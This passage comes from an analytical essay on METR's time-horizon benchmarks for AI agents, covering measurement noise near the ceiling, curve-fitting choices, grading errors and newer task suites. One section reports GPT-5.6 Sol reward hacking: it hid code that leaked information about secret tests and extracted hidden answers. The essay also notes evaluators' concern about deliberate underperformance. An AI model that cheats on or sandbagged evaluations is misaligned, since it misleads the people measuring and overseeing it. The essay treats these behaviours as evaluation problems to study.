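Running the agent more often costs far less than adding long tasks, but it reduces the standard error less. The GPT-5 agent, for example, had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and always passed or always failed the others. If each run on a mixed task has a 50% chance of success, six runs on each of the five tasks reduce the standard error only from 22 points to 19, and unlimited runs would reduce it to 18. If every run on all five tasks had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs per task would reduce it to 9 points. With results like the GPT-5 agent's, METR would need about 22 tasks of that length instead of five to reach 9 points.

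### The readings from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview

METR's published readings follow this pattern as models approach the longest tasks.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1, corrected | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 hours |
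| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | TH1.1, corrected | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart in February 2026, three weeks after releasing the new suite. The model's time horizon was about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and it lay above the previous trend line. But the estimate's upper bound was 13 times its lower bound, and David Rein of METR warned on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy." Lee concluded that Opus 4.6 was clearly better than earlier models, but that nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated.

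Lee also quotes Joel Becker of METR, who said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the reading, then about 14 and a half hours, to something like eight or 20. A check that METR (2026) published in March shows a similar sensitivity to a handful of tasks. The descriptions and solutions of 34 tasks in the suite are public, so they might have been in models' training data. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

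Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, the set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.5 had failed at least half of its attempts on four of the five RE-Bench tasks in TH1.1. Opus 4.6 passed three of those four every time and the other 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks gave no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 is also particularly good at optimization problems in general, which make up most of RE-Bench, so the scores look legitimate. Even so, a suite with a few more or fewer tasks of this kind would have given a very different horizon.

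The confidence intervals also leave out errors in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's or experts' estimates within a factor of four. These errors bias the top of the scale. If METR has many tasks that really take eight hours and overestimates some of them by a factor of two, the overestimated tasks join the small group listed at 16 hours. The longest tasks in the suite are therefore probably shorter on average than their listed lengths, and a model that passes them gets credit for more hours than it should.

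To test whether badly overestimated lengths for long tasks explained the high 50% horizons, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent models' horizons fell by 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. Such overestimates are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the high horizons, although this test doesn't correct errors in tasks listed below eight hours, such as a two-hour task listed at six.

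*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that these intervals are so wide that the suite cannot distinguish models with obviously different abilities. The intervals of GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially, although the newer model was plainly more capable.

METR may still be able to rank two models whose intervals overlap, although the complaint is fair about the size of the difference. METR calculates each model's interval separately, and most of the width comes from uncertainty about which tasks happened to be in the suite. Because both models attempted the same tasks, an unusually easy set would raise both horizons, so the comparison between them is more precise than either horizon alone. This advantage shrinks near the ceiling, where both models pass most of the long tasks and the ranking depends on the few that only one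 of them can do.

### The ceiling at 16 hours

By the end of February, METR already considered TH1.1 nearly saturated. On 8 May it added an early version of Mythos Preview, the first model to reach 16 hours, along with the notice about unreliable readings. According to The Decoder, METR explained that only five tasks are 16 hours or longer, so measurements in this range are unstable and less meaningful than those at lengths with more tasks. METR therefore stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours.

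The lower end of the interval still shows that Mythos Preview very probably had a horizon above eight hours on these tasks. The same couldn't be said of Opus 4.6, whose interval started at five hours. METR also said that the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones. That is consistent with the earlier example of five passes, because a much more capable model would pass nearly all the long tasks. METR would notice that, but couldn't tell whether the model's horizon was 100 hours or 1,000.

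Mythos Preview has a narrower interval than Opus 4.6, although its horizon is closer to the limit. This is probably because its success rate falls more steeply with task length. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, its 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes implies a slope of about 0.6. The March analysis puts Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at roughly 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.4. On Opus 4.6's flatter curve, the same error in the success rate produces a larger error in the horizon. The narrower interval therefore doesn't show that the suite measures Mythos Preview well, especially as the interval depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond the longest tasks.

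Marcus objected that the suite still had plenty of headroom at 80% success. Mythos Preview's readings at that threshold were well below 16 hours, but raising the threshold cannot help once a model passes almost every task, and another suite had already come close to that point.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks AI agents' cybersecurity abilities using time horizons, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the suite's longest tasks, even with this limit. AISI's researchers said that without the limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a reliable horizon.

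A token limit is therefore one way to keep a horizon finite. Testers could lower the limit until almost any agent failed often enough for them to measure its horizon. But the result would then reflect what the agent can do with few tokens more than what it can do with enough of them. The limit also makes the horizon harder to compare with METR's, since METR checks that each agent had enough tokens.

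AISI also tested the models on two simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, where they still sometimes failed. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts and an attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in three of ten. These results separate the two models, but they are success rates on two tasks and have the same drawbacks that the time horizon was supposed to remove.

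Adding longer tasks would raise the suite's ceiling, but models might soon reach it again. Lee estimated that tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours would keep METR's suite useful for at least a couple more years. That is about right if the horizon doubles every seven months, which is roughly the pace Lee's forecast is based on. But at the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November results, the horizon would pass 160 hours after only one year.

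### Runs in which the agent cheats

The way METR scores cheating can also let a few long tasks decide a model's horizon. METR (2026) encountered this in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1. Here, METR uses "cheating" to mean reward hacking, whether the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about METR's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

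METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent program. It calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

- **Cheating counts as failure.** This is METR's normal rule, and it gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- **METR leaves out the cheating runs.** The horizon is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
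- **Cheating counts as success.** The horizon is more than 270 hours.

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The gap comes entirely from how METR scores the same runs. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, the normal scoring rule puts the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview. A reader could use these runs to argue either that progress had stalled since February or that the horizon had jumped to nearly seven working weeks.

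Each of the three rules can bias the estimate. Counting cheating as failure treats the agent as unable to do the task honestly, although it may have cheated only because that was easier. Counting it as success credits the agent with an ability it may not have, because finding the answer in a hidden file does not show that it could have worked the answer out. Leaving the runs out is fair only if the agent cheats about equally often on tasks it can do and tasks it can't. It also removes data where METR has the least. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left no results on several of the most informative long tasks, which explains why the upper end of the interval is more than five working years.

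A made-up example shows why scoring matters much more near the ceiling. Suppose an agent attempts five 16-hour tasks, passes two honestly, fails one and cheats on two. It also attempts thirty 2-hour tasks, passes 15 honestly, fails 13 and cheats on two. The table gives the horizon that each group would imply on its own, at a slope of 0.6.

| Scoring of the two cheating results | From five 16-hour tasks | From thirty 2-hour tasks |
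|---|---|---|
| Failure | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| Left out | 36 hours | 2 h 22 min |
| Success | 79 hours | 2 h 44 min |

The same two results change the horizon eightfold in the small group and by about a third in the large one. This may be why cheating caused less trouble when models were further from the limit. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the normal rule and 13 hours, a little over twice as long, when cheating counts as success. The article is AI-generated, so its figures are less trustworthy than METR's own, but one would expect the gap to be smaller for a model with a shorter horizon.

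All three calculations also depend on METR's reviewers finding the cheating. Any cheating run they miss counts as an honest success under every rule. METR believes that the wording of the instructions and the prompts in the agent program can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers could get different horizons from the same model on the same tasks. A model that failed long tasks on purpose would get a horizon that was too low, however METR scored the cheating. METR has warned that capable models may hold back in evaluations, and it has improved its automatic monitors to catch deliberate underperformance as well as cheating.

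METR still had to judge how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was, and concluded that it was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It cited other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The scores are evidence, but they came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post before publication. (METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.) The trend is a weaker reason, because forecasters use horizon readings to check whether the trend is continuing. A tester who uses the trend to decide which reading to believe would tend to miss a real break from it.

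By September, METR was using a much smaller set of tests, and it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release with five tasks, including a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a set of conceptual reasoning exercises (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results on TH2, a set of longer tasks that are also harder to check, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

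## METR's longer and less checkable tasks of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published their update on 20 November. They tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research and development, where AI could speed up its own progress.

According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review coverage, METR added tasks estimated to take humans much longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

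### The new growth rate

The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months across TH1.1 and the longer tasks of TH2. The table compares this with METR's earlier estimates, which predate the March correction. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours at each rate.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
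| TH1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 22 months |
| TH1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 15 months |
| TH1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 10 months |
| TH1.1 and TH2 | about 110 days | 10 times | 12 months |

The new rate falls between the two earlier estimates from TH1.1, so it gives no sign that growth has slowed. The horizon is now doubling almost twice as fast as in METR's original estimate of March 2025, which put the doubling time at seven months. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, which makes the new figure look almost unchanged, but four months is close to METR's later estimate for models since 2023.

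The update came 196 days after METR's chart reached 16 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have grown to about 55 hours by then. To have two doublings of headroom in November, a suite would have needed tasks of about 220 hours, which is longer than a working month. An agent with a 55-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would still pass about 23% of those tasks, and the horizon would reach 220 hours in about seven more months.

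### Joining two suites

A trend across two task suites is only as reliable as the match between their task lengths. METR's January revision shows how much changing the tasks can alter a trend. On TH1, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes. The models were released 21 months apart, so the horizon doubled four times, or once every 5.2 months. On TH1.1, the same unchanged models had horizons of 3.6 and 214 minutes, which is almost six doublings, or one every 3.6 months. This example overstates the usual effect, because these two models had the largest fall and the largest rise in the revision.

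The best way to check the match is to run the same models on both suites, as METR did with 14 models in January. The strongest models help little here, because they pass so much of TH1.1 that their horizons on it are uncertain. Weaker models have reliable horizons on TH1.1 but may fail nearly everything in a much harder suite. The most useful models fail a good share of the long tasks in TH1.1 and still pass some of the new tasks.

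Errors in estimated task lengths could also distort the measured growth rate. Suppose the lengths in TH1.1 were correct but all the new tasks' lengths were too short by a factor of 1.58, the correction METR applied to a language model's estimates for the NanoGPT speedrun. A measured rise of four doublings that began on TH1.1 and ended on the new tasks would then be a true rise of about 4.7 doublings, and the true doubling time would be 3.1 months instead of 3.6. If the new lengths were too long by the same factor, the true doubling time would be 4.3 months.

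The trend would remain under any of these figures, but they mean that a difference of a few weeks between two doubling-time estimates is weak evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down.

### Why automatic scoring may favour AI

Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the central question is how far progress on automatically scored tasks carries over to work whose success is harder to measure. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use for work where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

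If a program can score a benchmark task, a developer can usually use a similar program to train models on similar tasks. METR's original suite therefore consists of the kind of work on which models can most easily improve. Adding longer tasks would not by itself solve this problem for the time horizon, because a suite could contain automatically scored tasks of every length up to a year and still provide little evidence about progress on other kinds of work.

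According to its page of running results, METR had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and that their measured performance dropped substantially in later work when it judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

However, grading open-ended work takes a lot of time. METR's ordinary evaluation of a model involves about 1,000 runs. If an expert spent half an hour grading each one, it would take 500 hours, or about three working months for one person. Testers could use fewer tasks or fewer runs, but they would be less certain of the task length at which the agent's success rate falls to 50%.

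Graders also make mistakes, which affect the measured horizon even if they are equally common on short and long tasks. The measured horizon is the task length at which graders pass half of the agent's work. The table shows the effect for an agent with a true horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6.

| Graders' mistakes | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 16 hours |
| Pass 10% of failed work | 21 hours |
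| Pass 20% of failed work | 29 hours |
| Reject 10% of successful work | 12 hours |
| Reject 20% of successful work | 9 hours |

The measured horizon is more than three times as long when graders wrongly pass 20% of failed work as when they wrongly reject 20% of successful work. If graders passed half of all failed work, the pass rate would never drop below 50% and the agent would seem to have an infinite horizon. Reward hacking has the same effect on automatic scoring because it turns failures into passes. But testers can fix a faulty scoring program and use it to rescore every run, whereas correcting human errors would require people to grade the work again.

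### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The task suits METR because its staff design evaluations themselves and can recognise one they would want to use. Designing evaluations is also part of AI research, because developers need good tests to tell whether a change has improved a model.

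METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements can both be true if the models improved enough to meet the bar but not enough to produce a design METR could use. The word "borderline" also suggests that slightly stricter raters might have put the same designs below the bar.

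In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A person can presumably judge an argument in much less than 16 hours, so the length of the work is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A model could therefore have a horizon of more than 16 hours on software tasks and still do worse than people on a much shorter task. The time a task takes people is useful for comparing similar tasks, but it can be a poor guide to which of two very different tasks is harder for an AI.

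The result also bears on whether models could take over the grading. A model that judged open-ended work as well as an expert could grade thousands of runs cheaply, and developers could use its scores to train other models. One result on philosophical arguments doesn't rule out such a grader for other subjects, but it is a reason to check model graders against people before relying on them. The lenient grading that may have made office tasks look too short in BRIDGE is another reason.

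These tasks do not extend the time horizon, because their results are ratings and comparisons instead of hours. A rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is an improvement, but it can't be converted into doublings of the time horizon. Like percentage scores, the ratings also reach a maximum, once every design is clearly above the bar. When a model's judgments are graded against experts' scores, the model can do no better than agree with the experts, even if its own judgment is superior.

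Testers could ask raters which of two designs is better and calculate ratings from the results, as in chess. Those ratings would have no maximum, but they would be informative only while the raters could tell which design was better. The ratings also would not measure how long a person would need to produce a design of the same quality.

Changes in judgment are therefore much harder to track than changes in the horizon. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. For example, raters must keep their standards constant to compare this year's designs with last year's. Mixing old and new designs without telling the raters which is which would help, though raters might still guess which designs are new if those are better.

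### Reactions to the update

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and thought a fuller understanding would take much more work, Newsroom America reports.

Naam published a sharper criticism the same day in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks because testers need to score success or failure mechanically, and that the resulting horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He credits METR with understanding this gap and working to reduce it, including in the new report.

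The judgment tasks support the first part of Naam's argument, since models did worse where mechanical scoring was difficult, but they do not measure the gap in hours. Naam's figures for the gap come from comparing laboratories' internal records with horizons converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they do not test METR's results on the longer tasks. OpenAI had just published such records, and people disagreed about why its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite.

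The gap matters because METR's update is meant to help show how much AI is speeding up AI research. Earlier in November, METR published a heavily redacted study of Anthropic. According to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI.

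A longer horizon on software tasks makes METR's explanation more plausible, because agents that can complete longer coding tasks can do more of the programming in a research project. But it cannot settle the dispute, because research also requires deciding which experiments to run and which results to trust. If models still make those decisions poorly, faster programming will speed up research only until the decisions become the bottleneck.

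## How the choice of curve changes the result

METR reads each horizon off a fitted curve, so a different curve through the same runs can give a different horizon. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 14.5 hours to just under 12 without rerunning the agent or changing any tasks.

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, explained the correction in a note that METR published on 20 March. As the suite ran out of hard tasks, results had become more sensitive to such choices, so he also refitted the data with eleven other curves.

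### The regularization mistake

Regularization is a standard way to stop a statistical model from fitting noise. The analyst adds a penalty for large parameter values, and the software looks for the best balance between matching the data and keeping the penalty small. METR's software looked for the curve with the highest value of:

C × (log-likelihood) − s²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve matches the agent's passes and failures, s is the slope, and C sets how much the match counts relative to the penalty. METR had set C to 10. Because the penalty is smallest at a slope of zero, every curve was slightly too flat. METR now uses a C of 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

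A flatter curve raises some horizons and lowers others. The curve still has to match the agent's overall success rate, so making it flatter roughly means tilting it around the middle of the data. The table shows this in a simplified case where the curve tilts around one-hour tasks.

| Success on one-hour tasks | Horizon at slope 0.6 | Horizon at slope 0.56 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 10.1 hours | 11.9 hours | +18% |
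| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour | none |
| 12% | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | −15% |

Barry describes the same pattern in METR's data. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak models and had less effect on those in between. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

The correction hardly affects the long-run trend. Opus 4.6's original horizon of 14.5 hours is 7.8 doublings above GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes. The corrected horizon is 7.5 doublings above it, so the doubling time over the three years between the two models rises from about 4.5 months to 4.7.

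### METR's alternative curves

Even without the penalty, a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on the shortest tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. One failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood as much as ten failures where it predicts 50%. The best fit is therefore a flatter curve, which predicts a lower success rate on short tasks and moves the 50% point to longer tasks. The suite has no tasks above 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

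Barry showed the problem by editing Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. An agent that improved in this way would move down METR's chart, which is a serious defect in a scale meant to rank agents. Of the models he checked, only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop, probably because it was closest to the ceiling.

His eleven alternatives deal with this in different ways:

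- One version of the logistic curve has the same slope for every model.
- Two versions have a reliability ceiling, which multiplies the predicted success rate by 0.995 so that even trivial tasks carry some risk of failure. One of them also treats an agent's repeated runs on a task as related.
- The Cauchy curve is another S-shape, but it approaches 100% much more slowly.
- The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long people or machines last, and treats an agent's failure as a death.
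- Two versions fit the logistic and Cauchy curves by squared error, which gives much less weight to surprising failures on easy tasks.
- Four methods assume no particular formula. They are a local regression, a spline, a fit that requires only that success never rises with task length, and a rolling average over tasks of similar length.

For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Opus 4.6 is the most sensitive, and its 50% horizon varies by a factor of about 1.5 between methods.

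Barry also tried to correct for random errors in the human times, which tend to inflate horizons near the ceiling. He added more errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to lengths with no errors. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6. The approximate figures in the second column are calculated from his percentage changes.

| Curve | 50% horizon | Corrected for errors in human times | Corrected, private tasks only |
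|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR's method) | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | about 11 h | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |
| Logistic, one shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

After the correction, the highest and lowest estimates on the full suite differ by only 15%. Most of the disagreement between these curves therefore seems to come from how sensitive each is to errors in task length. But the correction is very uncertain. Adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

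To see which curve predicts best, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and compared its predictions with the agent's results on the missing family. The logistic curve with one shared slope had the lowest error on both of his measures. Estimating a separate slope for every model apparently adds more noise than information. This result is a good reason to prefer the shared slope and suggests that about eight hours was a better estimate for Opus 4.6 than 12 hours.

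The Weibull curve did about as well as most of the logistic versions. Hamilton (2026) had already fitted it to METR's data and found that it fit seven models better than the logistic curve did and seven worse. The Weibull curve lets failure become less likely as a task goes on, which Toby Ord now accepts in place of his own assumption of a constant failure rate. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that a logistic curve and an exponential decay ranked models almost identically on a set of mathematics and programming puzzles and gave horizons of similar size. The logistic curve is thus a convenient summary of results near 50% success, but its good fit there is not evidence about how agents fail.

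Barry advises readers not to rely heavily on his corrected figures, but he found that reasonable curves generally give results within METR's confidence intervals. This is weak reassurance for Opus 4.6, whose interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Nearly all his changes also lower the 50% horizon. Using METR's own curve with private tasks and the correction for errors gives less than half the published figure, a difference of about four months of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

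He considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. His other main concern is that the time a task takes a human is a very imperfect guide to how difficult it is for a model.

### The curve through the horizons

Forecasters also have to choose a second curve, for how horizons grow with release date. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four such curves to the horizons of models measured on TH1.1, up to GPT-5.2. One was the usual exponential, two allowed faster growth, and the fourth levelled off. All four fitted the existing data about equally well.

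The curves give different forecasts. Of the two that grow faster than the exponential, the one that accelerates most reaches a one-month horizon ten months before the exponential does and a 125-year horizon about two and a half years before. The curve with a plateau almost never reaches one month. METR's later results are evidence against an early plateau, but they do not establish how fast growth will be at horizons of months or years.

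Kwa replied that METR's data go back to 2019 and that he expected an exponential, or something growing slightly faster, to fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older models and still found that the curves fit about equally well, although no single smooth curve followed the data well around the change of pace in 2024. The exponential had a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate, so a different statistical method gives about the same recent growth rate if one assumes exponential growth.

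### Separating difficulty from human time

Every success curve in Barry's note uses human time as the measure of difficulty. He named modelling the two separately as a reasonable change, but one too large for the note. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, made that change in October 2026, using METR's results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. Their first model is:

log-odds of success = a − b × f(log₂ t)

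Here a is the AI's ability, t is the task length, b is a slope shared by all the AIs, and f is a curve that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let f bend but not fall. They use a spline, which is a smooth curve made of pieces joined end to end.

Kwa wrote in January that a spline would be better than the logistic curve. METR had not used one, partly because it had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the original suite. Barry fitted a separate spline to each AI, but these did not outperform the shared-slope logistic. Nguyen and Fithian use one spline for all 26 AIs, so every AI's runs help determine the spline's shape.

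The second model uses item-response theory to give each task its own difficulty, scattered around the value that f predicts from the task's length. It also lets similar tasks be unusually hard or easy together, and it treats repeated runs by one agent on the same task as partly redundant. In METR's data, 83% of these sets of repeated runs are all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

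In both models, f is almost a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat and METR's tasks are about equally hard for AIs.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the models on held-out tasks. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, predicted each group from the other four, and scored the predictions in four ways. Two scores assess the predicted probabilities, and the other two assess the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by penalizing failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. They calculated each score with three task weightings, which gave 12 comparisons.

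Both models beat the shared-slope logistic in all 12 comparisons. Because the comparisons all use the same runs, this is weaker evidence than 12 independent wins would be, and for most individual AIs the difference is too uncertain to show which method is better. But the shared-slope logistic was the strongest available baseline, having beaten METR's published method in 11 of the 12.

The improvement comes mainly from AIs of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the bend does not help measure models near the ceiling. The bend can affect estimates of growth since 2023, because they start from the GPT-4 era. Halving or doubling GPT-4's horizon would change the doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 by 12% to 15%.

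### Equal multiples and equal gains

Increases from 3 to 30 minutes and from 30 minutes to five hours are both tenfold, so they cover the same distance on METR's chart, but Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the first is much easier.

A made-up example illustrates the difference. Suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except that the almost four doublings from 2 to 30 minutes add only one unit in total. Suppose also that the slope is 0.6 and the best agent's ability rises by one unit every four months.

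| Rise in 50% horizon | Added difficulty | Success on tasks at the old horizon | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 30 minutes | 0.85 units | from 50% to 62% | 3.4 months |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3.3 units | from 50% to 88% | 13 months |

If ability grew at a constant rate, the horizon would double every month on the flat stretch and every four months afterwards, and someone watching only the horizon might conclude that progress had slowed sharply. Conversely, if the horizon doubled every four months throughout, ability would grow only about a quarter as fast on the flat stretch as afterwards.

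Because f never decreases, we can still rank agents by hours, but multiplying the hours by the same factor does not always mean the same gain in capability. A constant doubling time shows constant progress only if each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

This criticism affects METR's published trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the ability scores from their second model, rescaled to match METR's chart, and found them almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). Their own horizons were further from METR's. An agent's ability score depends on its results at every task length, and the flat stretch is short enough that METR's straight-line method places the agent in nearly the right position. For the GPT-4 era, however, the method assigns the wrong number of minutes to that position.

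The roughly straight line on METR's chart is therefore good evidence that ability has grown steadily. This is ability in a narrow sense, where each extra unit multiplies an agent's odds of success by the same factor on every task in the suite. A rise from 50% to 73% success may still be worth far more on day-long tasks than on one-minute ones. Nguyen and Fithian do not reassess METR's finding of exponential growth, since they use release dates only to draw their charts.

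### What could happen on longer tasks

Difficulty may not keep rising by the same amount with each doubling of task length beyond the 30 hours that METR's tasks now cover. If each doubling above 16 hours added only half as much difficulty, the same growth in ability would take the horizon to a working month in about six months, instead of the 12 implied by METR's latest growth rate. If each doubling added twice as much, it would take two years. People who argue that very long tasks need few extra skills are in effect predicting that the curve will flatten.

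A straight-line model cannot show such a bend. Nguyen and Fithian propose two plots that testers could publish with their horizons. The first plots each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, along with the fitted curve f. Where the curve is steep compared with the scatter around it, human time predicts difficulty well. On METR's suite, human time predicts difficulty well overall, but poorly for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

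The second plot shows how the chance of success at fixed task lengths, such as 4 minutes, 15 minutes and one hour, changes from one AI release to the next. If human time has the same effect on difficulty at every task length, the lines are evenly spaced. In Nguyen and Fithian's version, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes are close together, which shows that an agent with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at tasks of any length.

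METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) already used a simpler check on whole benchmarks, excluding a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half the models had a slope below 0.25. The typical slope on METR's suite is 0.6. At 0.25, doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. A suite can pass this check as a whole and still contain a range of task lengths where human time is a poor predictor of difficulty, so testers would need to apply the check to each range.

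Finding a bend among month-long tasks would require many tasks of different lengths, and agents that pass some and fail others. Testers would also need accurate human times, which METR lacks for most of its longest tasks. Random errors in the times mix easier and harder tasks at the same listed length, which makes the curve look flatter than it is. If testers also underestimated the times for the longest tasks, a large rise in difficulty would appear to happen over too few hours, making the curve look steeper. Timing more people on the tasks of 2 to 30 minutes would be a quick way to find out how much timing errors contribute to the flat stretch there.

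## How the success threshold changes the result

METR's main chart uses a 50% threshold, the easiest success rate to estimate reliably. A stricter threshold gives a shorter horizon. How much shorter depends on how often an agent fails tasks it can usually do, and METR's runs provide little evidence about such rare failures.

### What a 50% chance means in practice

Of the tasks near its horizon, METR's GPT-5 agent always passed about a third, always failed about a third and sometimes passed the rest. A company that gave the agent 30 different tasks of about two hours could expect about 15 successes, with ten from tasks the agent always passes and about five from the ten it sometimes passes.

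Repeating the failed runs would help less than one might expect from the 50% success rate. If every task had an independent 50% chance, three attempts at each would solve about 88% of them. If a third of the tasks always succeed, a third always fail, and only the mixed third has a 50% chance, three attempts would solve about 63%, and further attempts could not raise that above 67%. The company would also need a way to recognise the successful attempts.

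An agent that fails half the time can still save time if its results are quick to check. Suppose a person checks the agent's result and does the task themselves whenever the agent has failed. For a two-hour task with a ten-minute check, the person spends an average of 70 minutes instead of 120. In general, this saves time only if the agent's success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the task takes the person.

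That condition can be hard to meet for short tasks. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on problems from METR's own code, the maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade each solution. At that average, an agent would have to succeed more than 70% of the time to save any time on a fix that takes a maintainer five minutes. For a 20-minute problem, a success rate of about 18% would be enough.

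In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Kwa writes that some tasks whose results are too hard to check or too dangerous to get wrong need a success rate of at least 98% before automating them is worthwhile. He also warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over, because even if an agent needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take more labour to fix.

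### Deriving the horizon at other thresholds

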